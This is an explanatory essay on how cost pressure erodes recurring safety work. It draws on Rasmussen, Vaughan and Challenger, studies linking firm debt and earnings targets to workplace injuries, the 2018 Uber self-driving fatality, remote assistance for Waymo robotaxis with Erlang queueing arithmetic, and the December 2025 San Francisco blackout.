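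The refinery had no comparison group, and BP announced in 1996 that it would close the site. Some workers left and those who stayed had a strong reason to prove its worth, so the game was not the only thing that changed. (Another company bought the refinery in 1998.)

### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

In the capability trap, workers skip maintenance in response to pressure from managers. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how a whole organisation can weaken its defences without anyone choosing to. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

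Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures move the organisation towards the boundary where accidents happen. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen likens to the random motion of gas molecules, and the variations that save money or effort tend to last. For example, a reviewer who skips a second look at an easy case finishes sooner and usually sees no bad result.

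Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so the failure of one has no immediate visible effect. Rasmussen argues that these defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time" when cost pressure dominates. The risk one person can safely take depends on which defences people in other departments have already let lapse. His example is the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, berths, cargo and schedule had all contributed to the accident, and none of the people who made them could easily see how they combined.

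When several teams each let their checks weaken, the combined effect is larger than any one team sees. Suppose a harmful item has to get past three independent checks, each run by a different team and each missing 10 percent of such items. One harmful item in 1,000 gets through all three. If every team lets its miss rate double to 20 percent, eight in 1,000 get through.

Rasmussen therefore adds that protection can fall in a way that doesn't show up in a budget, through many small adaptations that each seem sensible to the person making them. He expected wider safety margins to deteriorate under pressure too. Safety campaigns can counter this pressure, but only while they continue, so they are themselves recurring measures. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and give people a chance to practise working near it.

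### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

Even a visible warning may not stop the drift. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber O-ring seals failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years about damage to the seals. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarises her research into why NASA kept flying the shuttle. She had expected to find misconduct, but records in the National Archives led her to conclude that managers had followed every NASA rule for launch decisions.

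She found instead the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people treat an unexpected result as a sign of danger, then analyse it and reclassify it as acceptable. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, they reasoned that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and they recommended flying. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and engineers took the regularity as evidence that they understood the problem.

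NASA kept holding its safety reviews throughout this period, but the people in them gradually changed what they would accept. Vaughan's account therefore adds another kind of weakening, one that full staffing doesn't prevent. More measurement may not prevent it either, since the engineers inspected the damage after each flight.

Cost pressure still played a part. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, so future funding depended on keeping to the launch schedule. Budget cuts reduced the resources for testing and staff. As long as engineers had data suggesting that the joint was safe, they couldn't interrupt the schedule to find out why it was eroding.

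In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had come to accept foam strikes as normal in much the same way. NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger, but management later undid them. It gave contractors more work while job cuts left fewer people to oversee them.

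The board had invited Vaughan to take part, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, so its findings are not an independent test of her theory. The board also found that NASA did not normalise every warning. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked parts in the shuttle's plumbing. Engineers could clearly see how those faults could destroy a shuttle, whereas foam strikes looked like a maintenance nuisance. NASA was under cost and schedule pressure in both cases, so pressure alone doesn't determine which warnings people normalise.

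### Reasons to doubt the theory

Some upkeep spending is wasted. Du Pont was spending more than its rivals and getting less protection against breakdowns, and its successful plants eventually spent less on maintenance. Fitting a more durable seal to a pump, for example, lets a plant service the pump less often and keep fewer spares. If a firm cuts spending by 20 percent and makes each remaining dollar 25 percent more effective, protection doesn't change. A smaller budget is therefore weak evidence of decay unless someone has also measured what the money was achieving.

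Even a cut to useful upkeep may do little lasting harm. Rahmandad and colleagues built a model in which managers respond to a revenue shortfall by shifting effort from long-term capability to immediate sales. Capability always recovers if they respond mildly, but if they respond strongly, it can fall below a threshold where every shift makes the next shortfall worse. One simulated firm recovered from a 25 percent revenue shock but collapsed after a 30 percent one.

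The researchers think most firms are above the threshold most of the time. That would explain why many accounting studies find that firms which meet their earnings targets, sometimes by cutting investment, do well afterwards. But in the model, lost capability eventually reduces a firm's revenue. A company can neglect red-teaming for years without losing a sale, so good financial results after a cut don't prove that its safety measures still work.

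Accidents can be expensive enough to keep firms careful. If a cut in upkeep raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, its expected cost is $10 million a year, and a well-informed firm wouldn't make the cut to save less than that. The risk of an accident restrains a firm less when the firm can't estimate that risk or when much of the harm falls on other people. The owners of a firm worth $200 million generally can't lose more than that, so their expected cost from the same cut is at most $2 million a year.

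The commercial penalty for cutting upkeep can also come late. BP's refinery in Lima cut maintenance in the 1980s, and by the early 1990s it was performing so poorly that BP considered selling or closing it. That strong penalty took years to arrive, even though broken pumps interrupt production and are hard to ignore. A lapsed monitor doesn't interrupt production, so it is easier to overlook.

The hindsight objection is that Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and the investigators already knew how events had ended. If four firms in five trim maintenance, about four in five accident investigations will find trimmed maintenance, even if trimming has no effect on safety. To learn whether it does, researchers also need to know how many firms trimmed maintenance and had no accident.

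Vaughan took part of this objection seriously. Evidence that outsiders later saw as a clear warning had seemed mixed, weak or routine at the time. A damaged seal might be followed by several flights with no damage. She therefore reconstructed events in order, using what engineers knew at each point. The Columbia board similarly argued that the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette works only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. Reconstructing what people knew reduces hindsight bias, but it can't remove selection bias, because both investigations began with a lost shuttle.

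The evidence for the capability trap is less one-sided. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, compared a highly successful programme at a car maker with one that largely failed, both led by the same executive. They checked 64 interviews against company records and had the interviewees review the case histories. But they chose the programmes for their dramatic results, so the comparison leaves out ordinary firms, which may trim a little and recover.

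### What would count against it

A fair test would follow many firms from the moment they cut upkeep, including firms that never have an accident. Several results would weaken the theory. Firms under cost pressure might cut upkeep no more deeply than other spending that is equally easy to stop. Independent checks might find protection unchanged a year after deep cuts to a fast-decaying measure, which would suggest that the money had been wasted. Firms might usually restore upkeep at the first sign of trouble, which would make the trap rare even if the grace period is real. Industry-wide statistics might also show no link between shortage of money and accidents.

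Rasmussen's account needs more work before anyone can test it this way. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the original diagram doesn't specify what to measure, in what units, or where the boundaries lie. He tried to supply these for software that repeats failed requests by measuring the share of attempts that were repeats and setting a fixed limit on it. The share was 16.7 percent in two test runs, below the limit of 50 percent, but it had just risen in one and just fallen in the other, a difference that can't be seen from a single reading. But Krasnovsky set the limits by hand and has not yet shown that crossing them leads to a service failure.

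The threshold in Rahmandad and colleagues' model raises a similar difficulty. After a firm cuts upkeep, a defender of the theory can say the firm was above the threshold if nothing happens and below it if the firm collapses. To prevent this, researchers would have to estimate the threshold before the cut and predict which firms will recover.

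## Do companies short of money become less safe?

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) offers a partial test of whether a shortage of money makes firms less safe. It matches injury counts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics with the accounts of listed companies for 2002 to 2009. The sample covers 25,380 establishments (single factories, depots, shops or offices) belonging to 2,251 firms. These establishments averaged about four recordable injuries or illnesses per 100 employees each year.

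When firms had more debt, their workers had more injuries the following year. A one-standard-deviation rise in debt, such as from 20 percent of a firm's assets to 42 percent, was associated with an increase in injuries equal to 5.6 percent of the average rate. At an establishment of average size, with 353 employees, that means about 16 injuries a year instead of 15. Injuries that kept the worker off the job for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent of their average rate.

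Cohn and Wardlaw got these figures with *fixed effects*, a method that compares each establishment with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything permanent about a workplace. Heavy machinery, for example, is dangerous and also makes good collateral, so firms that use it may have both more injuries and more debt even if debt doesn't cause injuries. The method needs at least two observations of each establishment, and 7,918 establishments had them. They also controlled for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year.

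Debt in each of the two previous years predicted injuries, while debt in later years did not, which makes it less likely that firms were borrowing to pay for accidents. But firms with more cash and higher cash flow had fewer injuries only when Cohn and Wardlaw compared different workplaces. Both links disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time, so some lasting difference, such as better management, may explain why richer firms looked safer.

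Fixed effects also can't control for things that change over time within a workplace. For example, a growing firm may borrow to expand and hire inexperienced workers, who get hurt more often. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore caution against treating the debt result as strong evidence of cause and effect.

### Sudden gains and losses of cash

To better isolate cause and effect, they looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a one-time tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In the financial crisis, firms whose loans happened to fall due in 2008 struggled to replace them. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could spend on their other businesses, such as chemical plants.

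For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw paired exposed workplaces with similar unexposed ones and compared how their injury rates changed. If injuries fell by five per 1,000 workers at the exposed workplaces and by three at the unexposed ones, they would attribute the difference of two to the extra cash. The table shows each change as a share of the average injury rate.

| Event | Exposed workplaces | Estimated change in injuries | Change implied by one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
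|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | Those whose owners had foreign profits | 2.4% fewer | 8.7% fewer | Less certain when each pair comes from the same industry |
| Financial crisis | Those whose owners had much debt due within a year | 2.8% more | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil prices, 2002–2009 | Non-oil sites belonging to oil producers | 3.2% fewer for a 2.7-fold price rise | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 sites and 19 owners |

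The larger percentages are scaled up from smaller measured effects. The tax holiday, for instance, gave exposed firms only about 28 percent of a standard deviation of cash flow, so Cohn and Wardlaw multiplied its effect by 3.6 to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. They had to estimate the size of each cash shock, and they advise caution about the results. The 11.9 percent figure for the crisis also appears to be a misprint, because the coefficient they report works out to about 9 percent.

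Each event is weak evidence alone, but the three together are more convincing because they affected largely different firms and their results agree. A hidden cause would have to produce the same effect as cash all three times. The effects of the tax holiday and the oil price were also stronger in firms with more debt.

The evidence from state tax changes is more mixed. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examined 13 increases and 20 cuts in US state corporate tax rates. In the year after an increase, injury rates rose by 6 percent relative to workplaces in states with no tax change. A comparison of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border found a rise of 9.4 percent. Tax cuts brought no matching fall in injuries.

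Perhaps firms cut safety spending when money is short and don't restore it when money returns. But the estimated effect looks too large to come from lost cash alone. The average tax increase was 0.8 percentage points, which would cost a firm with taxable profits of 10 percent of its assets only 0.08 percent of its assets a year. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates imply that a loss this small would raise injuries by about a hundredth of the increase found in the tax comparison. Managers may have overreacted to the tax, or something else may have changed in those states at the same time.

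Foreign competition can also put firms under financial strain. McManus and Schaur's *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* found that growth in Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007 raised injury rates in competing US manufacturing industries, particularly at smaller establishments. In their theory, firms at risk of closing move resources from safety to productivity.

### Pressure near a target

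A profitable firm can also be under cost pressure, for example when it is about to miss an earnings forecast. Most finance executives in the survey by Graham and colleagues said they would respond by cutting spending such as maintenance. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) looked for the effect by comparing injury records at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with those at firms that missed or comfortably beat them.

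*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that injury rates were about 12 percent higher at firms that only just met earnings forecasts. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), from MEC&F Expert Engineers, gives a range of estimates from 5 to 15 percent in a sample of 868 firms. Among firms that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each employee produced more. Some workers may therefore have lost training or supervision, while others may have worked faster or longer.

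The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise an employer's insurance costs by more, and in firms with many government contracts. All three make injuries more expensive or harder for managers to ignore, which supports the idea that managers were cutting safety to raise earnings. But the comparison can't identify which firms did this. A firm that cut safety spending and still missed its forecast is counted in the comparison group, which would make the measured gap too small. A late rush of orders might also help a firm meet its forecast and lead to more injuries, even if the firm cut nothing.

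Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts' attention may discourage neglect of safety in general, even if their forecasts encourage it when a firm is a cent short of meeting them.

Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were far above or far below their profit goals, according to Brigham Young University. Every 10 percent of distance from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Airlines far below their goals may have been safer because skimping on maintenance would not have saved enough to reach them. If so, being short of money harms safety less than being close enough to a profit goal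 that a small saving would reach it.

Loan contracts create a different kind of threshold through *covenants*, which are conditions the borrowing firm must keep, such as holding its net worth above a set amount. If the firm breaks a covenant, even slightly, the lender can demand early repayment or tougher terms, and so gains influence over how the firm spends. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) compares firms just below the limit with firms just above it. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, assumes that firms close to the limit are alike except for which side they are on.

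Their sample covered 2,049 US firms from 2000 to 2017. After a breach, safety violations over the next four quarters rose by 22 percent, or by 25 percent among firms within 20 percent of the limit. Chatterjee and colleagues call these violations "accidents", but they are enforcement cases brought by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. Cases can start with a worker's complaint, so they might become more common after lay-offs even if the workplace is no more dangerous. Injury rates also rose in a separate check, which makes that explanation less likely.

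They also report that penalties rose by 83 percent. That figure is doubtful because the coefficient behind it would ordinarily mean a rise of about 15 percent, and it comes from a logarithmic scale that works badly when most firms pay no penalty. The design also has a weakness, since firms within 20 percent of a limit are not necessarily alike, and managers who see a breach coming may adjust their accounts to avoid it.

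The effect on violations did not appear among firms with low debt or the most unionised quarter of firms. Lenders rarely need to mention safety for it to suffer. Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms cut their workforce by about 10 percent in the year after a breach, leaving the remaining employees with more work.

### Airlines, nuclear plants and a contrary result on debt

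Economists have studied the same question in airlines since at least 1979, and public concern about it grew after the US government deregulated the industry. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. A rise in operating margin of 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

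In Rose's basic comparison, the estimated link between airlines' profits and their accidents fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimate became larger and more precise when she compared each airline with its own average over time. This counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have good managers who both make money and avoid accidents.

The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. For the largest, Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents. She suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise large airlines more closely, or that these airlines may have less trouble raising money. Results also differed by size for *incidents*, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Large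 airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, but this may partly reflect more careful reporting, since airlines have some discretion over what to report.

According to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary, *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) also linked lower margins to more serious accidents. Debt mattered only for airlines that owed more than they owned. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found that US airlines as a group had more accidents and incidents when fuel prices, short-term interest rates or stock-market volatility rose. Stamolampros used employees' online reviews of their employers to test whether employee stress was the cause, and safety violations to test whether managers' decisions were. The violations explained more, though they are a crude record of managers' decisions.

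Other researchers found little or no link between a company's finances and its safety. Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* describes three of these results. Golbe (1986) found almost no statistical relationship between airlines' profits and their safety. Talley and Bossert (1990) found that airlines' profitability was linked to how much they spent on maintenance, but that maintenance spending had no significant link to accidents. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, drew on more than 1,000 inspections of nuclear plants and found no evidence that an owner's financial strength, judged by its bond rating, affected safety.

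Small samples can explain some of this. The average airline in Rose's data had 1.3 accidents a year, so a fall of 7 percent means about one fewer accident per airline in ten years. When Rose split her data into ten-year periods, the link stayed in the same direction but became too uncertain to rely on. Earlier studies such as Golbe's covered only a few airlines over short periods.

Talley and Bossert's result is harder to dismiss because it concerns upkeep directly. If less maintenance doesn't lead to more accidents, a cut in maintenance doesn't show that safety has fallen. But maintenance budgets are a poor measure of maintenance quality. An airline with old aircraft spends more on repairs than one with new aircraft, just as Du Pont's plants spent more than their rivals and broke down more often. Federal rules also set a minimum, so spending may vary mostly above the level at which planes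 become dangerous. Frequent inspection may likewise leave nuclear plant owners little freedom to economise on safety.

Golbe and Filer studied 5,492 OSHA inspections of 793 plants in 13 industries between 1972 and 1987. Plants whose owners had higher profit margins had fewer serious violations, as the theory predicts, but in general so did plants whose owners had more debt. The threat of bankruptcy might make managers more careful, because an accident could put the firm out of business.

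Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small, that the analysis lacked fixed effects, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that lead to injuries without breaking any rule. Golbe and Filer suggest how that last possibility could arise. OSHA's safety standards mostly specify machinery, and lenders prefer firms to spend on things they can inspect and repossess. An indebted firm may therefore buy the required guards but spend less on training and supervision. It would then pass more inspections but have more injuries. If so, debt shifts firms from recurring safety measures to one-time ones. No one has tested this directly, and the rise in violations after a covenant breach doesn't fit it well, though a sudden breach differs from a steady level of debt.

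### When private equity firms buy companies

A private equity firm typically buys a company with a lot of borrowed money and aims to sell it at a profit within several years. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* reports a finding by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw that injury rates fell significantly after such buyouts, contrary to what the results on debt would suggest. They argue that a company that leaves the stock market no longer has to please investors every quarter and can concentrate on running its operations well.

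In nursing homes, by contrast, studies have found lower staffing and higher patient mortality after private equity firms took over. One reason for the difference may be who gets hurt. An employer pays for a worker's injury through insurance premiums, lost production and higher wages for dangerous work. A nursing home loses much less when a frail resident's health declines, because families can't easily tell whether poor care was the cause, and moving a resident is difficult.

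The kind of safety measure probably matters as well. A new owner can make a factory both safer and more productive by replacing an old machine. A nursing home protects its residents largely through nurses' time, which is also one of its biggest expenses, so an owner has few ways to cut costs without weakening a recurring safety measure.

If that explanation is right, private ownership can make a company safer or less safe. The company is under less pressure to meet quarterly forecasts but has more debt to repay, and the outcome depends on whether safer operation also saves the owner money.

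### Do unsafe firms pay for it?

*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) found that safer organisations generally had significantly lower odds of survival, based on records of more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years. The researchers had expected safe workplaces to last longer because they would attract and keep better staff. The result suggests that neglect of safety does not generally correct itself through unsafe firms going out of business.

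A study described in Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* measured safety by claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or threatened a permanent disability. Organisations with claims survived up to 56 percent longer than those without. The advantage was greatest for large, old organisations. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, it lasted until claims passed roughly $9 million in a quarter, a level few would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and high claims were more likely to threaten young, small or fast-growing organisations.

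This does not mean that injuries help firms survive. A busy firm is likely to have both more injuries and better prospects than one that is winding down. Pagell and colleagues allowed for growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but sometimes had only indirect measures of them. They couldn't identify how claims and survival are connected, though one possible explanation is that firms save money on safety.

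Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries hurt a firm's owners. When a listed firm's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its market value the next year was 6.1 percent lower. They estimated that each injury cost the firm about $99,000, but warned that this figure rests on many assumptions. Firms with more injuries could still survive longer, since a company can stay in business for decades while being worth less than it might have been.

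A firm can save money by neglecting safety even if each injury costs it $99,000. If an average establishment saves $150,000 a year by leaving two safety posts empty, and has one extra injury a year as a result, it comes out ahead by $51,000. The injured worker bears any losses the firm doesn't cover. Pagell and colleagues conclude that the market alone won't make workplaces safe.

### Which safety work was cut?

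In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, blamed it at least partly on an explicit decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs. A worn part in safety equipment may go unnoticed until the plant needs it, unlike the failing pumps at BP's refinery in Lima.

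An investigation like this can identify the part, the decision and the reason for it, but it leaves out refineries that put off the same repair and had no explosion. Injury statistics cover thousands of workplaces that never had a disaster, but they can't connect an injury to anything a manager decided not to buy.

Workplace injury figures are also of little use for judging the risk of disasters. The leading causes of injury are falls, overexertion and contact with objects, and a plant could reduce all of these while its alarms and relief valves decayed. The Texas City explosion would appear in the national figures as one very bad year at one establishment.

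The figures also don't separate recurring measures from one-time ones. Cohn and Wardlaw's list of safety spending includes safer machines and hoisting cable that recoils less when it breaks, as well as training, supervision, maintenance and checks that people follow procedures. If injuries rise when a firm is short of money, the firm may have stopped training people, postponed buying a new machine or sped up the line. Caskey and Ozel come closest to separating these explanations, but they measure total discretionary spending, and the share that goes to safety is unknown.

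Companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, so researchers can't easily tell from published accounts whether safety work suffers when money is short. They would need records of training hours, overdue repairs and missed inspections from the same workplaces over several years, including both lean and good periods.

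## What happens when few people back up many driverless cars?

Companies rarely publish how they staff their safety work, but accident investigators can obtain the records. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber had taken a second operator out of the car, rarely checked recordings of the operators who remained, and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

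Uber used to put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and could take over, while the other used a laptop to label events that might interest the engineers. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made labelling simple enough for one person to do both.

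The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if her attention lapsed. On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

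Uber had cameras that filmed its operators, but these could protect people only if someone kept reviewing the recordings, and supervisors usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in the crash, who had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

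Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that a standard car of the same model might have avoided the woman or hit her more slowly. Uber's replacement system was weaker in some respects. To avoid reacting to false alarms, it delayed hard braking for one second, and it would not brake hard to soften a collision it could no longer prevent. It relied on the operator to act in an emergency.

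Removing the second operator reduced the supervision of each car. The tablet only partly replaced that operator, because it made labelling easier but did not help monitor the road. Uber's total spending on operators may not have fallen, since it could spread the same people over more cars. Its explanation shows that it wanted to test more cars, which is a form of cost pressure, but not that it wanted to save money. The NTSB attributed the poor oversight of operators to an inadequate safety culture.

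When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The frequency only had to be changed once, but Uber had to pay the second operator for every shift.

### How remote assistance works

The people who support commercial driverless taxis work in offices, and each of them serves many cars. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how these staff work. Most said the staff only give advice. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks have to stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway.

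Waymo's reply to Markey describes the process in more detail. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents, and software assigns it to an agent certified to answer that type of question. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool. Each exchange typically takes seconds, and the car usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives.

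Agents don't watch particular cars, unlike the Uber operator, whose job was to notice danger unprompted. They can't prevent a sudden collision, because the car has to brake or swerve by itself. They mainly help hesitant cars get moving safely. A separate US team handles collisions and talks to the police.

The service needs a lot of upkeep. Waymo recertifies all its agents every six months and randomly tests 45 percent of them for drugs and alcohol every three months. Supervisors review samples of the agents' work and coach them monthly, and an agent who makes a mistake has to retrain before returning to live requests.

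Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Roughly half the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty.

Neither ratio shows how busy the agents were. If each car sent one request every 340 miles, an agent would receive about one an hour, but if each sent one every five miles, the agent would receive 68. The number of requests per mile is therefore the most important missing figure.

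*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies asked (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo told Markey that the figure would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. May Mobility said that companies measure interventions differently, so the numbers could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies, but a company could still show whether its own requests for help are growing faster than its staff.

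Markey's report also criticizes Waymo for using overseas agents, who hold Philippine rather than US driving licences. It gives a median one-way signal delay of 250 milliseconds between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 milliseconds for an agent in the US. The extra tenth of a second would matter to someone steering a car remotely, but matters much less to someone answering a question from a stopped car. If no agent is free, the car can wait for minutes.

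Zoox's reply was the most informative about that risk. The company says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them, move requests to another centre, or reduce the workload by withdrawing robotaxis when it can't find more staff quickly.

### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

Suppose cases reach a review queue at random, an average of 80 an hour, and each takes a reviewer six minutes on average. That is eight hours of work every hour, so eight reviewers would be enough only if cases arrived evenly and nobody was ever idle. Because arrivals are uneven, reviewers sometimes have nothing to do, and they can't recover that lost time when several cases arrive together.

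The *Erlang C formula*, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, estimates the resulting wait. Let *a* be the hours of work that arrive each hour (here 8) and *c* the number of reviewers. The chance *P* that a new case has to wait is:

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

The average wait is *P* × (handling time) / (*c* − *a*). With ten reviewers, *P* is 0.41, so the average wait is 0.41 × 6 / 2, or about 1.2 minutes. With nine, *P* rises to 0.65 and the divisor falls from 2 to 1, so the average wait rises to about 3.9 minutes. With eight, the divisor is zero and the queue grows without limit.

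The table also shows what happens if arrivals double to 160 for one hour and then return to 80. Ten reviewers complete 100 cases in the busy hour and leave 60 waiting. They can then handle 20 more cases an hour than arrive, so they catch up in about three hours. Nine reviewers have 70 cases waiting after the busy hour and reduce the backlog by only 10 an hour, so they take seven hours.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over 30 seconds | Time to clear the backlog after one doubled hour |
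|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all | Never |
| 9 | 89% | 3.9 minutes | 60% | 7 hours |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2 minutes | 35% | 3 hours |
| 12 | 67% | 13 seconds | 10% | 1 hour |
| 16 | 50% | Under 1 second | Under 1% | Little or no backlog |

Removing one reviewer in ten saves 10 percent of wages, but it roughly triples the ordinary wait and more than doubles the recovery time. On a normal day, a manager might accept a four-minute wait for cases that aren't urgent. The longer recovery time doesn't show until there is a surge, so the cut may seem acceptable until then.

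Keeping enough people for a surge is expensive. Sixteen reviewers could absorb the doubled hour, but on ordinary days they would be idle half the time. At an invented cost of $30 an hour, filling the six extra posts around the clock would cost about $1.6 million a year. A company under cost pressure therefore has a reason to cut them, and cutting only a few would hardly change its average waiting times.

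### The San Francisco blackout

The Erlang formula assumes that each case arises independently of the others, but the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025 caused many Waymo cars to need help at about the same time. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that when a car asks an agent to confirm that it may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, it waits until someone responds. Waiting is a reasonable precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block a city's streets.

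More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, because Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which would average about two per car in the area.

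People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A count of crashes would not include these delays.

Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually tried to reach Waymo's executives himself. San Francisco told the utilities regulator that its 911 dispatchers had faced long waits, but acknowledged that its records couldn't fully show how the cars had affected emergency work.

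The available figures don't quite support blaming a simple shortage of agents. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that most exchanges with agents take only seconds. Even if every crossing had required a 30-second confirmation from an agent, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes.

This calculation uses February's staffing figure and leaves out the cars that got stuck. Some agents would have been busy with other cities or lacked the right certification. Even so, the calculation suggests that requests came in bursts, that stuck cars took much longer to handle, or that Waymo assigned requests badly. More agents would have shortened the queue in any of these cases, but adding them may not have been the cheapest fix.

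In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests poor queue management as one possible explanation. He has seen driverless-car companies use inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, and warns that this can cause delays that keep growing. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answered requests in order of arrival might have spent time on a car that couldn't move until another agent freed the one in front.

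Blocked cars can also generate new requests. In the earlier example, ten reviewers finish the busy hour with 60 cases waiting and enough spare capacity to clear 20 an hour. If every three waiting cases cause one new request an hour, those 60 cases add 20 an hour, and the backlog stays at 60. A slightly larger backlog would keep growing even after the surge ended. To stop the growth, the company would have to add staff, answer the cases that were blocking others, or take cars off the road. Waymo paused its service in the area as the outage continued.

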